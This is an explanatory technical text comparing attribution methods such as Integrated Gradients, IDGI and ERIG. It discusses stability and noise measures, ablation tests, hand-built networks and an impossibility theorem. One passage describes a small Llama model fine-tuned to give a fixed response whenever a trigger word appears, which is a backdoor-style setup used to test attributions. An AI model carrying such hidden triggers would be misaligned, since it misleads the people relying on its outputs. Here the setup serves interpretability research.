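To measure stability, the ERIG paper changed each of 100 images in 50 random ways, by at most 0.1 per input value, and recorded the largest Euclidean change in the map. Across the six networks, IG's maps changed about 1,600 to 16,000 times as much as ERIG's. But this measure depends on the scale of the attributions, so dividing them all by 1,000 would make any method score as 1,000 times more stable without making its maps more informative.

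A second measure divides the change in the map by the size of the map, and the change in the input by the size of the input. With this correction ERIG's lead is much smaller.

| Change in the other method's map ÷ change in ERIG's | Unnormalised | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1,600 to 16,000 | 4 to 84 |
| IDGI | 31 to 200 | 3 to 17 |

For each network, the ratio of the first column to the second shows how much of the lead comes from scale. For IDGI, the ratio is roughly 6 to 12. IDGI and ERIG distribute the same total, but ERIG spreads it much more evenly, so its maps have a smaller Euclidean norm. IG's maps have a larger norm still because their positive and negative values can cancel in the total.

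The best method can differ between the two measures. On a vision transformer trained to recognise cat and dog breeds, ERIG had the smallest unnormalised change of the six methods (0.0064) but the largest relative change (26.0, compared with 10.2 for IG).

The relative measure still favours flat maps. Suppose half of 100 pixels have an attribution of 1.1 and the other half 0.9, and a tiny change to the image swaps the two groups. The pixel ranking reverses, but the map changes by only about 20% of its size.

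Random changes may also miss the worst case, so the paper reports a search for changes that altered the maps of IG, IDGI and ERIG as much as possible without altering the prediction. The relative change in ERIG's maps was still 4 to 63 times smaller than in those of the better of the other two methods. However, the search was designed to increase the angle between the old and new maps, which is always small when both are nearly flat.

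Some instability is also correct, because the network's own behaviour can change quickly. Users may read attributions as advice on how to change a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that this advice can be wrong when a method's attributions vary continuously with the input. The advice can fail near a decision boundary, where the right direction of change switches.

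### Noise estimates

The simpler of the paper's two noise estimates compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, using the weights

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| −2 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |

The weighted sum is zero wherever the map is constant or changes at a steady rate, so it mostly measures abrupt variation from pixel to pixel. The noise score is −log₁₀ of the estimated variance, so a higher score means less estimated noise. Fine detail that the network uses can count as noise, and a map with the same value everywhere would get an infinite score. The score also depends on scale, since dividing every attribution by 10 adds 2 to it.

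The paper presents the noise score as a substitute for the stability tests that takes little computation. Across 36 combinations of network and method, the score's rank correlation was 0.91 with the unnormalised change but only 0.52 with the relative change. Without ERIG, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.17. Noise and stability thus correlate mainly when both measures depend on scale.

The noise score also indicates how flat ERIG's maps are. On ResNet101, ERIG scored 16.8, which corresponds to flicker of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. If the output rises by 0.5 between baseline and input, then by completeness the average attribution per pixel is about 10⁻⁵, or 2,500 times the flicker. IDGI's flicker on the same network is about twice that average. ERIG's map is therefore probably almost uniform, with a pattern made up of very small differences between pixels.

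This would explain ERIG's combination of results. Insertion and deletion use only the ranking, and the overlap test stretches the map to fill the range from 0 to 1, so all three depend on the ripple. The unnormalised stability measure depends mainly on the uniform part. The ripple carries information, because ERIG's rankings score about as well as IDGI's, but the stability results give little evidence that the ripple is stable.

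### Why ablation is not the ground truth

Ablation, which removes features and records the change in output, can make the same attributions look right or wrong depending on how many features are removed at once. For F = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), IG gives each feature ½. Removing either one changes nothing, so IG looks wrong, but removing both lowers the output by 1, which matches the sum of IG's attributions. No pair of attributions can match all three results, because the single removals require both attributions to be 0 and the joint removal requires them to sum to 1.

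The mismatch can also go the other way. For the product of two hidden neurons, the effects of removing each one summed to twice the output. Ablation measures the effect of removing one feature while the rest stay, whereas IG divides a total among all of them. The same difference favoured gradient × activation over conductance in the 2018 tests of hidden neurons.

Tests on larger sets of features have the same problem. Reveal-IG did best on both of Murphy and Shrestha's networks, but its summed attributions for random sets of pixels had a correlation of only about 0.08 with the effect of removing those pixels. The attributions may be bad, but interactions between pixels also limit how well any method that assigns one number to each pixel can do, and that limit is unknown.

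FunnyBirds, the synthetic bird dataset that the ERIG paper also used, reduces the problem by removing whole body parts. On a vision transformer, the average rank correlation between a part's attribution and the effect of removing it was 0.30 for IG, 0.33 for IDGI, 0.53 for ERIG and 0.56 for SmoothGrad. The designers of FunnyBirds also know which sets of parts are enough to identify each species, so a separate test allows for redundancy by comparing the attribution map with the sufficient set that fits it best. On the same network, IG recovered 89% of the parts in that set, IDGI 93% and ERIG 96%.

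### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can also build the network by hand, so that they know how it computes its output. Lee and colleagues wrote small networks that each perform one kind of reasoning and measured the squared error of several methods.

| Mean squared error | IG | Gradient × input | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical AND | 0 | 0.094 | 0.010 | 0.355 |
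| Logical OR | 0 | 3.287 | 0.010 | 0.352 |
| A value of zero is informative | 0 | 11.899 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.128 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 |

IG matches the expected attributions to three decimal places in every row except the last. But knowing the mechanism doesn't determine how to divide credit among the features. Lee and colleagues derived the expected attributions by setting features to a reference value, usually 0, so those attributions depend on this convention for ablation.

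Lee and colleagues say that zero gradients cause the error in the last row. For example, let F = max(x₁ − 2x₂, 0), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Along the straight line, x₂ cancels x₁ from the start, so the gradient is always 0 and IG gives both features 0. This satisfies completeness, since the output is 0 at both ends, but it hides the features' opposing effects. The Shapley value gives ½ and −½ because it also includes the effect of x₁ while x₂ is still 0. In networks that Lee and colleagues trained on the same task, IG's error was only 0.060, possibly because the cancellation was spread over many neurons.

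IG did worst on text. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that responded to the trigger most reliably, removing words one at a time put all the attribution on the trigger word. Shapley sampling put 67% there and IG only 4%, with large variation between prompts. The task suits word removal perfectly because a single word controls the response, but 4% is still a serious failure. Lee and colleagues suspect that the cause is IG's straight path between word embeddings, because the points between two words do not correspond to any text.

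Researchers also disagree about whether an attribution should describe the model or the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes IG, Shapley values and pixel-removal tests for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, and x₂ is the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal, and IG with a zero baseline gives x₂ an attribution of −x₂. This correctly describes the model, which does use x₂, and misleads only users who take it to mean that x₂ is related to the signal.

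### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns local questions, such as whether raising one feature would raise or lower the output. Specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the output would rise, and sensitivity is the chance when it would fall, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that with any complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

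a sum that tossing a coin already reaches, with ½ for each.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the range the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not.

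Two functions of one feature show how the proof works. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| F = 1.5x up to x = 0.8, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness forces the two attributions to be equal. Changing the function far from the input can produce any combination of attribution and local behaviour. If only one of a model's many features affects the output, linearity ensures that this feature still gets the whole difference in output. IDGI is not linear, but it also gives the whole difference to such a feature, so the same counterexample applies to it.

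The theorem concerns the least favourable model, and trained networks may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility by averaging over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of the models.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. IG and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

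Local methods have no general guarantee either. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that gradients carry no information about piecewise constant functions, because they are zero almost everywhere. It also distinguishes informative explanations from faithful ones, since an explanation can agree perfectly with the model and still add no information beyond the prediction itself.

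The theorem shows only that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, which include IG, cannot guarantee answers to local questions. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is closer to their description. It gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, where "complete" describes the ranking, not the sum of the attributions.

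For local questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on nearby inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of ε within a distance δ. With n random evaluations, their test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations are enough to reach 92%. The number needed grows exponentially when features can act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about 20,000 evaluations.
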